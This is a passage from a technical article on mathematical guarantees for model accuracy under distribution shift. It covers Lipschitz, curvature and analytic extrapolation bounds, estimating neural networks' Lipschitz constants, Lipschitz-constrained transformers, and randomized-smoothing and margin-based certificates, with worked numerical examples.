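The curvature bound starts with a slope of 0.2, but its slope grows with distance and passes 1 at r = 0.8. Beyond that point the curvature bound rises faster than the Lipschitz bound, and it overtakes it at r = 1.6. If we know both constants, we can cap the slope at 1, which gives the combined bound in the last column. For a loss with a maximum of 1, the Lipschitz bound becomes vacuous at r = 0.99, the curvature bound at 1.22 and the combined bound at 1.31, all before the crossover.

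With the curvature bound, better training lowers the slope term as well as the floor. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the curvature bound at r = 0.5 drops from 0.235 to 0.135, while the Lipschitz bound drops only from 0.51 to 0.50. Even with a perfect fit, the curvature bound is still M · r²/2, which is 0.125 here.

To bound the error on a whole deployment distribution, we average over its inputs:

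error on Q ≤ ε + 2√(εM) · E[r] + (M/2) · E[r²].

The average distance is no longer enough to compute the bound. The bound is 0.235 if every input lies 0.5 beyond the edge, but 0.36 if half lie at the edge and half lie 1 beyond it, even though the average distance is the same. For inputs with several coordinates, the argument works along a straight line from each deployment input, as long as a length of at least 2√(ε/M) of that line lies in the region where the error is at most ε.

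The curvature bound can be only slightly better than the Lipschitz bound for steep functions. The two sigmoids used earlier, with factors 8 and 12, have second derivatives of at most about 6 and 14, so M is 20. If ε is 0.09, the largest difference between the sigmoids, the Lipschitz bound becomes vacuous 0.18 beyond the edge and the curvature bound at 0.20.

Balazard recounts that Kolmogorov solved Landau's problem for derivatives of every order in 1939, for functions on the whole line. If the k-th derivative is at most M, the slope is at most a constant times ε^(1−1/k) · M^(1/k), so a small ε lowers this bound more as k grows. But making a sigmoid steeper by a factor of a multiplies its k-th derivative by a^k, so M can grow very quickly with k.

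### Taking the limits from the data

All these bounds need a constant that the data do not provide. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) instead assume that, for a chosen order q, the target function's q-th derivative in each direction stays everywhere between the lowest and highest values it takes on the training support.

With q = 1, the construction starts from any point x0 in the support. Moving from x0 to a new input x, the target rises at least as much as the lowest slope would give and at most as much as the highest would, so each x0 gives a lower and an upper limit on the target at x. Pfister and Bühlmann keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. For larger q, they follow the Taylor expansion at x0 and use the extreme derivative values only for its last term.

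Suppose the hardened fraction is 0.4 at reading 5, and its slope in the training range lies between 0.05 and 0.1. At reading 7 the fraction must then lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A Lipschitz constant of 0.1 gives a wider range, 0.2 to 0.6, because it also allows the fraction to fall. If the slope is the same throughout the training range, the upper and lower limits coincide and the extrapolation is exact.

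These limits apply only to the target, so the predictor need not be smooth. Its output at x is known, and its error there is at most the distance from that output to the farther limit. Predicting the midpoint of the limits minimizes the worst-case squared error.

Distance from the data matters less here than in the basic bound. For example, if the target changes only with the first coordinate, the limits coincide at every input whose first coordinate occurs in training, however unusual its other coordinates are. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the gap between the limits by the typical size of the noise to score how risky an extrapolation is.

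They also provide a procedure, Xtrapolation, that estimates the limits from any regression method's predictions at the training inputs. In simulations, the target was piecewise linear in one coordinate, and the training data left out a quarter of each coordinate's range. As the sample grew, the estimates approached the correct limits when they were based on random forests, support vector regression or neural networks, but not when they were based on a straight-line fit. Half of the test points lay outside the support. The error rose sharply after the first 50% of points when they were ranked by distance to the nearest training point, but only after about 75% when they were ranked by the new score, because the score also identified points outside the support where the prediction was reliable.

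These simulations satisfied the assumption by design. To test the method on real data, Pfister and Bühlmann predicted the mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalones from measurements such as length and weight. They divided each dataset by size into eight groups, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. Standard intervals meant to contain 80% of the answers contained fewer than that in some groups, even after a calibration step called conformal prediction. The extrapolation-aware intervals avoided this shortfall but were somewhat too wide.

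Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that the assumption holds on both datasets, though they call it "uncheckable" in general. The test is also milder than it may seem, because only the smallest and largest of the eight groups require extrapolation beyond the sizes of the others.

When the assumption fails, the limits can be narrow and wrong. For example, the target for the resin that hardens suddenly is the sigmoid with factor 8. If all training readings are below 4, the slope over the training range never exceeds 0.003, so the method with q = 1 puts the fraction at reading 6 below 0.006. The true value is 0.9997. A Lipschitz constant of 2 would have given correct but uninformative limits of 0 and 1.

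### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if its Taylor series at each point converges to it nearby. Such a function extends to complex numbers close to the real line, and its values on any interval determine it wherever it extends. Exact data on an interval would therefore allow extrapolation without error, but if the data contain a small error, the extrapolation error depends on how far the function extends into the complex plane and how large it becomes there.

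For training inputs between −1 and 1, the usual measure of reach is the Bernstein ellipse, which lies in the complex plane and has foci at −1 and 1 and half-axes that sum to ρ. It crosses the real line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2, or about ±1.67 for ρ = 3. Suppose Δ is analytic inside this ellipse, with |Δ| ≤ A there and |Δ| ≤ ε on the training interval.

To bound Δ at an input x > 1, set x = (z + 1/z)/2. This substitution maps the ring of complex numbers z with size between 1 and ρ onto the ellipse with the training interval cut out. The inner edge of the ring corresponds to the interval, where |Δ| ≤ ε, and the outer edge to the boundary of the ellipse, where |Δ| ≤ A. Hadamard's three-circle theorem then says that the logarithm of the maximum of |Δ| on a circle in the ring lies at or below a straight line between log ε and log A, as a function of log |z|. Since x corresponds to z = x + √(x² − 1),

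|Δ(x)| ≤ ε^γ · A^(1−γ), with γ = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ.

The exponent γ is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 where the ellipse ends. For ρ = 3 and x = 1.25, z is 2 and γ is 1 − log 2/log 3, or about 0.37. With A = 1, the bounds are:

| Input x | Exponent γ | Bound, ε = 0.01 | Bound, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
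| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This bound goes to zero everywhere inside the ellipse as ε goes to zero, whereas a Lipschitz or curvature bound keeps a fixed remainder. But it shrinks slowly, and at x = 1.25, dividing the bound by 10 requires dividing ε by about 500.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, find the same exponent for recovering an analytic function from equally spaced samples, each wrong by at most ε. Their method fits a polynomial by least squares, and its error is of order ε^γ, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows towards the end of the ellipse. They also show that no other method can do meaningfully better, by constructing a function that stays below ε on the training interval but grows outside it at the rate in the theorem. Errors in the samples could make every sample of this function zero, so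 no method can distinguish it from the zero function.

The ellipse can end close to the interval [−1, 1] even when the function is smooth at every real number. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth on the whole real line but becomes infinite at i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids these points has ρ = 1 + √2 and ends at x = 1.41. For the narrower curve 1/(1 + 2x²), the ellipse ends at x = 1.22. Polynomial fits to exact samples on [−1, 1] converge to each function up to the end of its ellipse.

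Functions that are analytic in the whole complex plane, such as the sine, have no such barrier. In *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018) study such functions when they grow at most like e^(τ|z|) and are sampled with a signal that weakens with distance from the centre. As this weakening approaches a sharp cutoff, the distance over which one can extrapolate scales roughly like log(1/ε)/τ, where ε is the error in the samples. Doubling this distance therefore requires squaring ε, for example reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples contain essentially no information about the function beyond this distance, in what they call the "forbidden" region.

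### How fast a polynomial can grow

Polynomials are also analytic everywhere, and yet they extrapolate very badly. If a polynomial of degree n is at most δ in size on [−1, 1], its size at an input x > 1 can be as large as δ · T_n(x), where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial

T_n(x) = (z^n + z^(−n))/2, with z = x + √(x² − 1).

At x = 1.5, z is about 2.62. An error of at most 0.01 on the training interval can grow to 0.035 for degree 2 and to about 76 for degree 10.

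This does not contradict the bound for analytic functions, because that bound also depends on A. On the ellipse with ρ = 3, the same polynomial of degree 10 reaches a size of about 295, so the assumption A = 1 excludes it. A guarantee therefore needs not only analyticity but also a limit on the function's size at complex inputs, where nobody can take measurements.

Demanet and Townsend control this growth by keeping the degree low. A higher degree fits the function better but amplifies errors in the samples, and their formula balances the two effects. For ρ = 3, ε = 0.01 and A = 1, it gives degree 4. If the errors can take any pattern up to size ε, samples beyond about the first 70 do not improve the guarantee. Averaging more samples helps when the errors are independent random noise, but the number needed to make the extrapolation arbitrarily accurate grows exponentially with the degree.

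### What could justify the assumption

The best argument for assuming strong smoothness comes from physics. *Into the danger zone* notes that mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations, including those for heat and diffusion, depend analytically on the equations' parameters. If a network learns to predict such solutions, the smoothness of its target therefore follows from the equation, regardless of the training data.

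Its guarantee multiplies the in-distribution error instead of adding a distance. Let K be the largest possible ratio, for two models in the class, between their greatest difference on the deployment region and their root-mean-square difference on P. Then for every model g in the class,

worst error of f on the deployment region ≤ worst error of g there + K · (error of f on P + error of g on P),

with root-mean-square errors on P. If the class contains a model that is accurate in both regions and K is moderate, a small training error implies a small deployment error. A large Wasserstein distance is then no obstacle. If 100 inputs spread evenly over a cube and each side of the cube grows by 10%, W1 is already about 0.58, enough to make many additive bounds useless.

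For polynomials of one input, K grows exponentially with the degree. *Into the danger zone* proves that K can be much smaller in high dimensions if the target varies more and more gently with the later inputs. A polynomial then needs few high powers, and a suitable set of k terms keeps K below √k. Two of the experiments used a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both, the networks' deployment error kept falling as training data were added, despite large Wasserstein distances, though more slowly than the in-distribution error. The theorems cover hand-designed networks that imitate polynomials, and the guarantees for these networks are no better than those for the polynomials.

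The constants are harder to justify outside physics. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) models data as the output of a smooth generating function and derives conditions under which a model can handle inputs outside the training support. These conditions depend on the function's smoothness and the inputs' distance from that support. The paper acknowledges that its global smoothness constant may be too strict if the function is better behaved in the region of interest. It suggests a local condition instead, but this requires an assumption about a region where there are no labels.

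*Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) replaces much of this assumption with other knowledge of the new region. An anchor is a function, such as a coarse simulator or an older model, with a certified limit δ on its distance from the target in that region. By the triangle inequality, the predictor's error is at most its distance from the anchor plus δ. If an oven simulator is accurate to 0.05 between readings 5 and 10, and the predictor stays within 0.1 of it, the predictor's error is at most 0.15 over that range. The guarantee depends on δ being correct, which must be established from physics or from measurements in the new region.

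The predictor must meet the smoothness assumption too, unless we bound the target directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its slope jumps where they meet, so it has no finite M and neither the curvature bound nor the analytic bound applies to its signed error. Networks with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid or tanh, are analytic, but steep ones have singularities close to the real line. The sigmoid with factor 12 becomes infinite at complex readings 0.26 away from 5. If the training readings run from 3.6 to 6.4, the largest ellipse that avoids these points ends at 6.42, which is 0.02 past the data. The bound from slopes alone was informative up to 0.18 past the data.

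Extrapolation can reach further when the function is analytic in a region other than an ellipse. Batenkov and colleagues cite a result by Trefethen for functions analytic in an infinitely long strip around the real line. For these functions, the exponent of ε never reaches zero, but it shrinks exponentially with distance. It shrinks faster when the strip is narrower, so a steep network again loses accuracy a short distance beyond the data.

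## How large the smoothness constant of a neural network is

The slopes in the oven example came from a formula, which gives a sigmoid with factor 12 a Lipschitz constant of 3. A neural network may have billions of weights, and no simple formula gives its steepest slope, so we need to compute an upper limit on L_f from the weights. We then use this limit in place of L_f in the error bound. A loose limit shrinks the informative radius, which can't exceed B/L_f even if ε and the target's slope are both zero.

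### Multiplying the layers

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another. If the first layer increases distances by a factor of at most L_1 and the second by at most L_2, the two together increase them by at most L_1 · L_2. For a network with k layers,

L_f ≤ L_1 · L_2 · … · L_k.

When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the layer's smoothness constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't increase the product of the layers' constants.

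The product of the layers' norms is usually too high because the layers rarely all stretch the same input as much as they can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

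Activation functions make the product of the layers' norms an even looser bound. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its constant is 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and its second adds the two numbers that the ReLUs output. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it is computed as if both units could be active at once, when at least one of them is always zero.

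A method by Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) uses such facts about the activations. In the small network, let two inputs differ by Δ, and let a and b be the differences in the outputs of the two units. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further, so a² ≤ aΔ and b² ≤ −bΔ. Adding these gives a² + b² ≤ (a − b)Δ. The network's output changes by a + b, and

(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − b)Δ − (a − b)² ≤ Δ².

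The last step holds because Δ² minus the expression before it is the square of Δ − (a − b). The constant is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact. In a larger network, there is an inequality of this kind for every unit. A semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, finds the combination of these inequalities that gives the smallest provable constant. The computation required grows quickly with the number of units.

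Bound propagation takes less computation and works on a limited region of inputs. It passes a range of values through the network, layer by layer, to find units that stay on or off throughout the region. For inputs between 1 and 2, the second unit of the small network receives values between −2 and −1, so it is always off. Without it, the product of the norms is 1. On a larger region the ranges widen, fewer units are certain to stay on or off, and the limit becomes looser.

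No known method computes the exact constant efficiently. The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth, and any of them could be the steepest. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the constant is NP-hard.

### Sampled slopes are only lower bounds

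The largest gradient norm over a network's training inputs is easy to compute, but it is only a lower bound on L_f, because the network may be steeper at other inputs. A guarantee requires an upper bound on L_f, so it can't be based on this value.

Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured the gap between upper and lower bounds on the smoothness constant of a small, fully connected network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 96.9% accuracy. To get a lower bound, Bose took pairs of test images and divided the change in the network's output by the distance between the images.

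| Method | Value | 1 / value |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms (upper bound) | 2,042 | 0.0005 |
| Semidefinite program (upper bound) | 801 | 0.0012 |
| Largest ratio observed (lower bound) | 18.9 | 0.053 |

The last column gives the largest radius at which each value would still yield an informative bound, assuming the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, so even the semidefinite bound becomes uninformative after a change about a thousandth as large. The third radius would be valid only if the true constant were 18.9.

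The observed value depends on how many images one compares, although Bose calls it the "actual" constant. In a second MNIST experiment, the largest ratio was 20.6 in sets of 50 images and 27.9 in sets of 5,000. Two different digits are also usually far apart, so their ratio averages over any steep stretch between them. The true constant lies between the observed value and the semidefinite bound, which differed by a factor of more than 40 in the first experiment.

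The range can be much narrower if the network's design limits its slope. *LipSSM* (2026) describes a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating an internal state. The model's design guarantees that its constant is at most 1. In every configuration tested, an optimiser searching for the model's steepest point found slopes just below 1. The search alone could not rule out steeper slopes, but together with the guarantee it shows that the bound of 1 is nearly exact.

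### Why attention has no global constant

In a transformer, an attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole sequence. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of the token's vector with each of the others and applies the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the smoothness constant of the softmax itself is 1/2, and reports ratios of output change to input change of up to 0.4999 on scores from the language model GPT-2.

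The trouble comes from the dot products. Take three tokens with one coordinate each, at q, s and −s, and let all of the layer's weights be 1. The output for the first token is

(q · e^(q²) + s · e^(qs) − s · e^(−qs)) / (e^(q²) + e^(qs) + e^(−qs)).

At q = 0 the slope of this expression with respect to q is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The slope grows without limit as s grows, so no single constant bounds it for every s. When the other tokens are large, a tiny change in q moves nearly all the weight from one of them to the other.

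Dot-product attention has a finite constant if the size of its inputs is limited. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a version that uses squared distances instead of the dot product. Its constant doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, but still depends on the length of the sequence. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can amplify changes without limit when the entries are nearly equal, unless the designer adds a small constant to the divisor.

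### Transformers trained with a limit on L

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept a finite upper bound on L throughout training. They measured the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the distance between two prompts by the largest RMS difference at any token position. They limited the size of the inputs by keeping the RMS of each token embedding, the vector that represents a token, at or below 1.

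They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of its square root. The core attention operation then has a constant of at most

max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)),

where |q|, |k| and |v| are the largest sizes of its three inputs, called queries, keys and values. They also changed the residual connections. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so a block with a constant of 1 can double the constant of the whole network. Newhouse and colleagues instead took a weighted average, with weight 1/N on the block and 1 − 1/N on its input, where N is the number of residual connections. If each block has a constant of 1, so does the average.

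These formulas still depend on the weight matrices, so after every training step the researchers scaled down any matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap. They used the optimiser Muon, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so they could calculate how much reduction each step needed. On a small image classifier, this cut the bound from 7,619 to 15.2 at the same accuracy, about 45%. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of characters correctly with a bound below 2.

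The results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, where accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Cap on weight norms | Upper bound on L | Accuracy | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 10^−110 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 10^−264 |
| None (baseline) | none | 39.4% | none |

The model with a cap of 16 also needed four times as much training text as the baseline. When the researchers made the architectural changes without capping the weights, training diverged.

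The bound grows so fast because the architecture has 24 residual connections. With a cap of 16 on each weight matrix, a block of two matrices can have a constant of 256, so the weighted average of the block's input and output has a constant of up to 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6. Twelve such blocks give about 10^13. Attention contributes most of the rest, because the limit on its constant contains the product of two activation sizes, which can grow several-fold at each block.

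The last column of the table assumes no in-distribution error, a target that never changes, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output. If the average in-distribution loss instead equals the measured error rate, the radius falls to 0.021 for the first model and 4 × 10^−265 for the third. Any two different inputs stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers are much farther apart than 10^−264.

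Even a smoothness bound of 10 is too high to be useful for ordinary changes to text. Two unrelated embeddings of RMS size 1 are about 1.4 apart, so replacing one token in every prompt can produce a shift that large, which is 14 times the largest possible radius for the first model.

The true constant of the third model may be far below 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the activations stayed far from the worst case that the calculation allows. But this is again an observation on sampled inputs, so it can't replace the upper bound in a guarantee.

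### Networks with a constant of 1

Image classifiers without attention have done better. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. This gives each such layer a constant of exactly 1 and keeps the product of the constants from becoming loose with depth. Instead of using convolutions, the networks shift parts of the image's features sideways or up and down, which also preserves length. The activation function takes absolute values of some coordinates.

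A constant of 1 is not enough by itself, because dividing any network's outputs by its constant L achieves that but also shrinks the gaps between the scores of different classes. Training must therefore produce large gaps, which are used to calculate a distance within which each prediction can't change. Hu and colleagues report the share of ImageNet test images that a network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that the prediction won't change within a given distance. Each row is a model with about 2 billion parameters, trained for that distance.

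| Certified distance | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Larger networks did better, and the gains had not levelled off at this size. But a distance of 1 is small for a photograph. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 0.26% of its range moves the image that far.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. They conclude that, as of October 2026, nobody had certified a transformer at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

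Theory suggests that this gap is not due to a basic limit on what smooth transformers can represent. Furuya and colleagues designed an attention layer that moves each token a small step downhill on a convex function defined by the other tokens. If the step is small enough, two points moving downhill on the same convex function never get further apart. For a fixed context, the layer therefore has a constant of at most 1 with respect to the token it is processing.

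The layer also has a finite constant with respect to the context, where changes in the context are measured by the Wasserstein distance between distributions of tokens. Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers made of such layers can approximate any function whose slope is at most 1 in the token and limited in the context, provided that the tokens stay in a bounded region. The result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. They prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

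### Fitting noise requires a steep function

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on L for models that fit noisy data. Suppose there are n training examples, whose inputs have d coordinates and a length of about 1, and a class of models with p parameters. Let v be the average variance of the noise in the labels. Then, with high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is below v by at least m has

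L_f ≥ c · m · √(n · d / p),

where c depends on the input distribution and on logarithms of the other quantities.

The theorem requires the labels to be bounded and to contain real noise, so that v is above zero. The parameters must not be extremely large, and a small change in them must change the model's outputs only slightly. The inputs must also be spread out in many directions, meaning that any function with slope L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. Gaussian inputs and points on a sphere satisfy this, and the proof also covers mixtures of such distributions with not too many components.

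The proof depends on this last condition, called isoperimetry. Under it, a fixed function with slope L varies so little that its chance of matching the noise well enough to lower the error by m is only about e^(−n·d·m²/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, ignoring logarithms. For any of them to be likely to match the noise this well, p must be at least about n · d · m²/L², which rearranges to the bound.

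For example, the CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each. A model with 50,000 parameters could in principle fit every label, but the factor √(n · d / p) would then be about 55. Reducing this factor to 1 takes about 154 million parameters. The constant c in the proof is small, so the theorem is more useful for this scaling than for exact numbers. The theorem implies that small models can't be smooth if they fit the noise, but it doesn't imply that large models are smooth. It gives no lower bound if the labels have no noise or if training stops before the model fits the noise.

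### Smoothing by random inputs

Adding random noise to the inputs makes a classifier's average accuracy smooth even if the network is steep. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses this to avoid computing L. Before each prediction, the method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the input, then runs the original classifier once.

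Let h(x) be 1 if the original classifier is right at x and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of the randomised classifier at x is the average of h over the cloud of noisy inputs around x. If two inputs are close, their clouds overlap. The average of a function between 0 and 1 can differ between the clouds by at most their total variation distance, which for inputs at distance r is

erf(r / (2√2 · σ)),

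where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. So the accuracy at a single input can fall by at most this much if the input moves by r and keeps its label.

As in the basic bound, the last step averages over a transport plan. The error function bends downwards for positive distances, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average distance. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, then

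lost accuracy ≤ erf(W / (2√2 · σ)).

With σ = 1 and W = 0.5, this is erf(0.177) = 0.197, or 19.7 percentage points. A randomised classifier with 80% accuracy in training would be at least 60.3% accurate in deployment.

| W, with σ = 1 | Most accuracy lost | Guarantee from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 points | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 19.7 points | 60.3% |
| 1 | 38.3 points | 41.7% |
| 2 | 68.3 points | 11.7% |

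The guarantee becomes vacuous at W = 2.56. The curve's maximum slope is about 0.4/σ, at zero, so the randomised accuracy has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ, however many layers the network has.

Smoothing a network with noise reduces its accuracy on the original distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation equal to the full range of each pixel. The noise vector has a length of about √3,072, or 55, while the guarantee covers an average shift of less than 2.56. Less noise preserves more of the image but makes the guarantee decline faster with distance. In an experiment on deliberately altered training images, Kumar and colleagues found that smoothing kept accuracy on clean and altered images similar but substantially reduced accuracy overall.

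Smoothing reduces accuracy less when one knows what kind of change to expect. For changes of hue, Kumar and colleagues rotated the hues of each CIFAR-10 image by a random angle from the full circle. The randomised image then has the same distribution whether or not its hues were already rotated, so the total variation distance is zero. They certified 87.9% accuracy for hue shifts of any size. For shifts in colour balance, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled it and discarded the other two, which gave 87.1% at any distance. Both accuracies were already this low in training, because the randomisation had removed some information about colour.

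These guarantees don't need the target's slope because they measure the distance between labelled examples, and that distance is infinite if a label changes. They cover shifts in which each input moves but keeps its label, such as a change in lighting. If the deployment data contain more cats and fewer dogs, no transport plan can pair every image with another of the same class, so W is infinite even if the images look similar. The hue certificate also covers only changes of hue, so it doesn't apply if the images are blurred as well.

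### Local and averaged slopes

Yao and colleagues pointed out that the constants in the basic bound need to hold only on a set that contains the training and deployment inputs. If we replace them with a limit on the slope in some region, the region must also contain the straight lines between the inputs that the transport plan pairs, because the error can change anywhere along those lines.

Slopes measured only at the two ends can miss a large change between them. The sigmoid with factor 8 is nearly flat at readings 4 and 6, but it rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between them. Its average slope over this distance of 2 is about 0.5, which gives a change of about 1, while the global constant of 2 gives a limit of 4.

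Bound propagation can compute an upper bound on the predictor's slope over such a region without any labels. This bound holds away from the training data as long as the region contains the deployment inputs and the line segments connecting them to the training inputs. Balls around the training inputs are enough only if the shifted inputs stay inside them. Any bound on the target's slope there is still an assumption.

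For transformers, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove a different kind of local limit. In a fixed transformer with k layers, replacing one token other than the last in a prompt of n tokens changes the final output by at most

C · (ln n)^(k−1) / n,

where C depends on the model. This goes to zero for very long prompts, because each token receives less and less of the attention. For 12 layers, however, the factor after C falls below 1 only beyond about 5 × 10^17 tokens, so the limit is of little use for prompts of ordinary length.

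Slopes averaged over the training inputs can also give a valid bound if we limit the curvature. Let G be the root-mean-square slope of the signed error Δ over P, and let M limit its second derivative in every direction. For each pair in a transport plan, Taylor's theorem gives

|Δ(x)| ≤ |Δ(x′)| + |∇Δ(x′)| · |x − x′| + (M/2) · |x − x′|².

Now average over the plan with the lowest average squared distance, whose square root is W2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of the middle term is at most G · W2, so

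error on Q ≤ ε + G · W2 + (M/2) · W2².

For the two sigmoids used earlier, the predictor's root-mean-square slope over the training readings is 0.85 and the target's is 0.69, so G is at most 1.54, whereas the steepest slopes add up to 5. With M = 20 and every reading shifted by 0.1, the bound is 0.02 + 0.154 + 0.1, or about 0.27, compared with 0.52 from the basic bound. The distance at which the bound becomes vacuous rises only from 0.196 to 0.246, because the curvature term soon dominates. A ReLU network has no finite M, so even very small slopes at the training inputs can't give this kind of guarantee.

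## Classification, thresholds and text: when the target is not smooth

A network's numerical output may change gradually, but a classifier turns it into one of a few classes, and the correct answer is also a class. Suppose the factory only wants to know whether at least half of the resin has hardened. The correct answer is "yes" for readings of 5 or more, but a classifier answers "yes" only for readings of 5.001 or more. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If every reading moves from 4.9995 to 5.0005, W1 is only 0.001, but the error rises from 0 to 1.

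In classification, both the prediction and the correct answer jump between classes, so L_f and L_f* are infinite and the basic bound is vacuous at any distance above zero. The Hellinger bound still applies because it doesn't use slopes. Adding random noise to the inputs also helps, because it smooths out the jumps. Another option is to use the score that a classifier computes before it chooses a class.

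### Replacing the jump with a ramp

Let f(x) now be the score, with Lipschitz constant L_f. The classifier answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. The correct label y is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". When the answer is right, the margin y · f(x) is positive and grows as the score moves further from zero.

The ramp loss of width γ is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 above that. Its slope is at most 1/γ in magnitude, and it is never below the 0-1 loss.

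Now match training inputs only with deployment inputs that have the same label, and let W1 be the least average distance under this rule. Within a matched pair, the label is fixed, so the margin changes by at most L_f · |x − x′| and the ramp loss by at most L_f/γ times the distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

average ramp loss on Q ≤ average ramp loss on P + (L_f/γ) · W1.

The left side is at least the error on Q. On P, only inputs with a margin below γ have any ramp loss, and none has more than 1. Therefore

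error on Q ≤ (share of P with margin below γ) + (L_f/γ) · W1.

The bound does not include the target's slope because the matching pairs only inputs with the same label. If 5% of P has a margin below γ = 0.5, L_f = 2 and W1 = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.45, compared with an expected error of 0.5 for a coin toss on any distribution.

These numbers fit an oven whose training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with the score f(x) = 2(x − 5) and a correct threshold of 5. The margins are then also spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the share below γ is γ/10.

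| Ramp width γ | Share below γ | Slope term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

As γ shrinks, the share approaches the true training error, which is zero here, but the slope term grows without limit. The best width gives a bound of 0.28. For comparison, suppose the sensor drifts, so the readings change but the resin and its label do not. The most harmful drift with an average of 0.1 takes every reading within 1 of the threshold and moves it just across, which makes 20% of the answers wrong.

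As with the certified image classifiers, rescaling the scores does not help, because only the ratio γ/L_f matters. This ratio is how far an input with margin γ can move before the classifier's answer might change.

### When no input moves far

W1 allows a few inputs to move a long way. The guarantee is much better if every input moves only a little, as Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) showed for linear classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They measure a shift by the smallest distance ρ for which a plan can turn P into Q, label by label, without moving any input further than ρ. With γ = 1 and L_f · ρ below 1, their proof gives

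error on Q ≤ (average ramp loss on P) / (1 − L_f · ρ).

An input that is misclassified after it moves had a margin of at most L_f · ρ before, so its ramp loss was at least 1 − L_f · ρ. When L_f · ρ < 1, the fraction of such inputs is therefore at most the average ramp loss on P divided by 1 − L_f · ρ. In the oven example, the average ramp loss is 0.05 for γ = 1, so a drift of at most 0.1 per reading gives a bound of 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. If the ramp loss on P is zero, the error stays at zero until some input has moved by 1/L_f.

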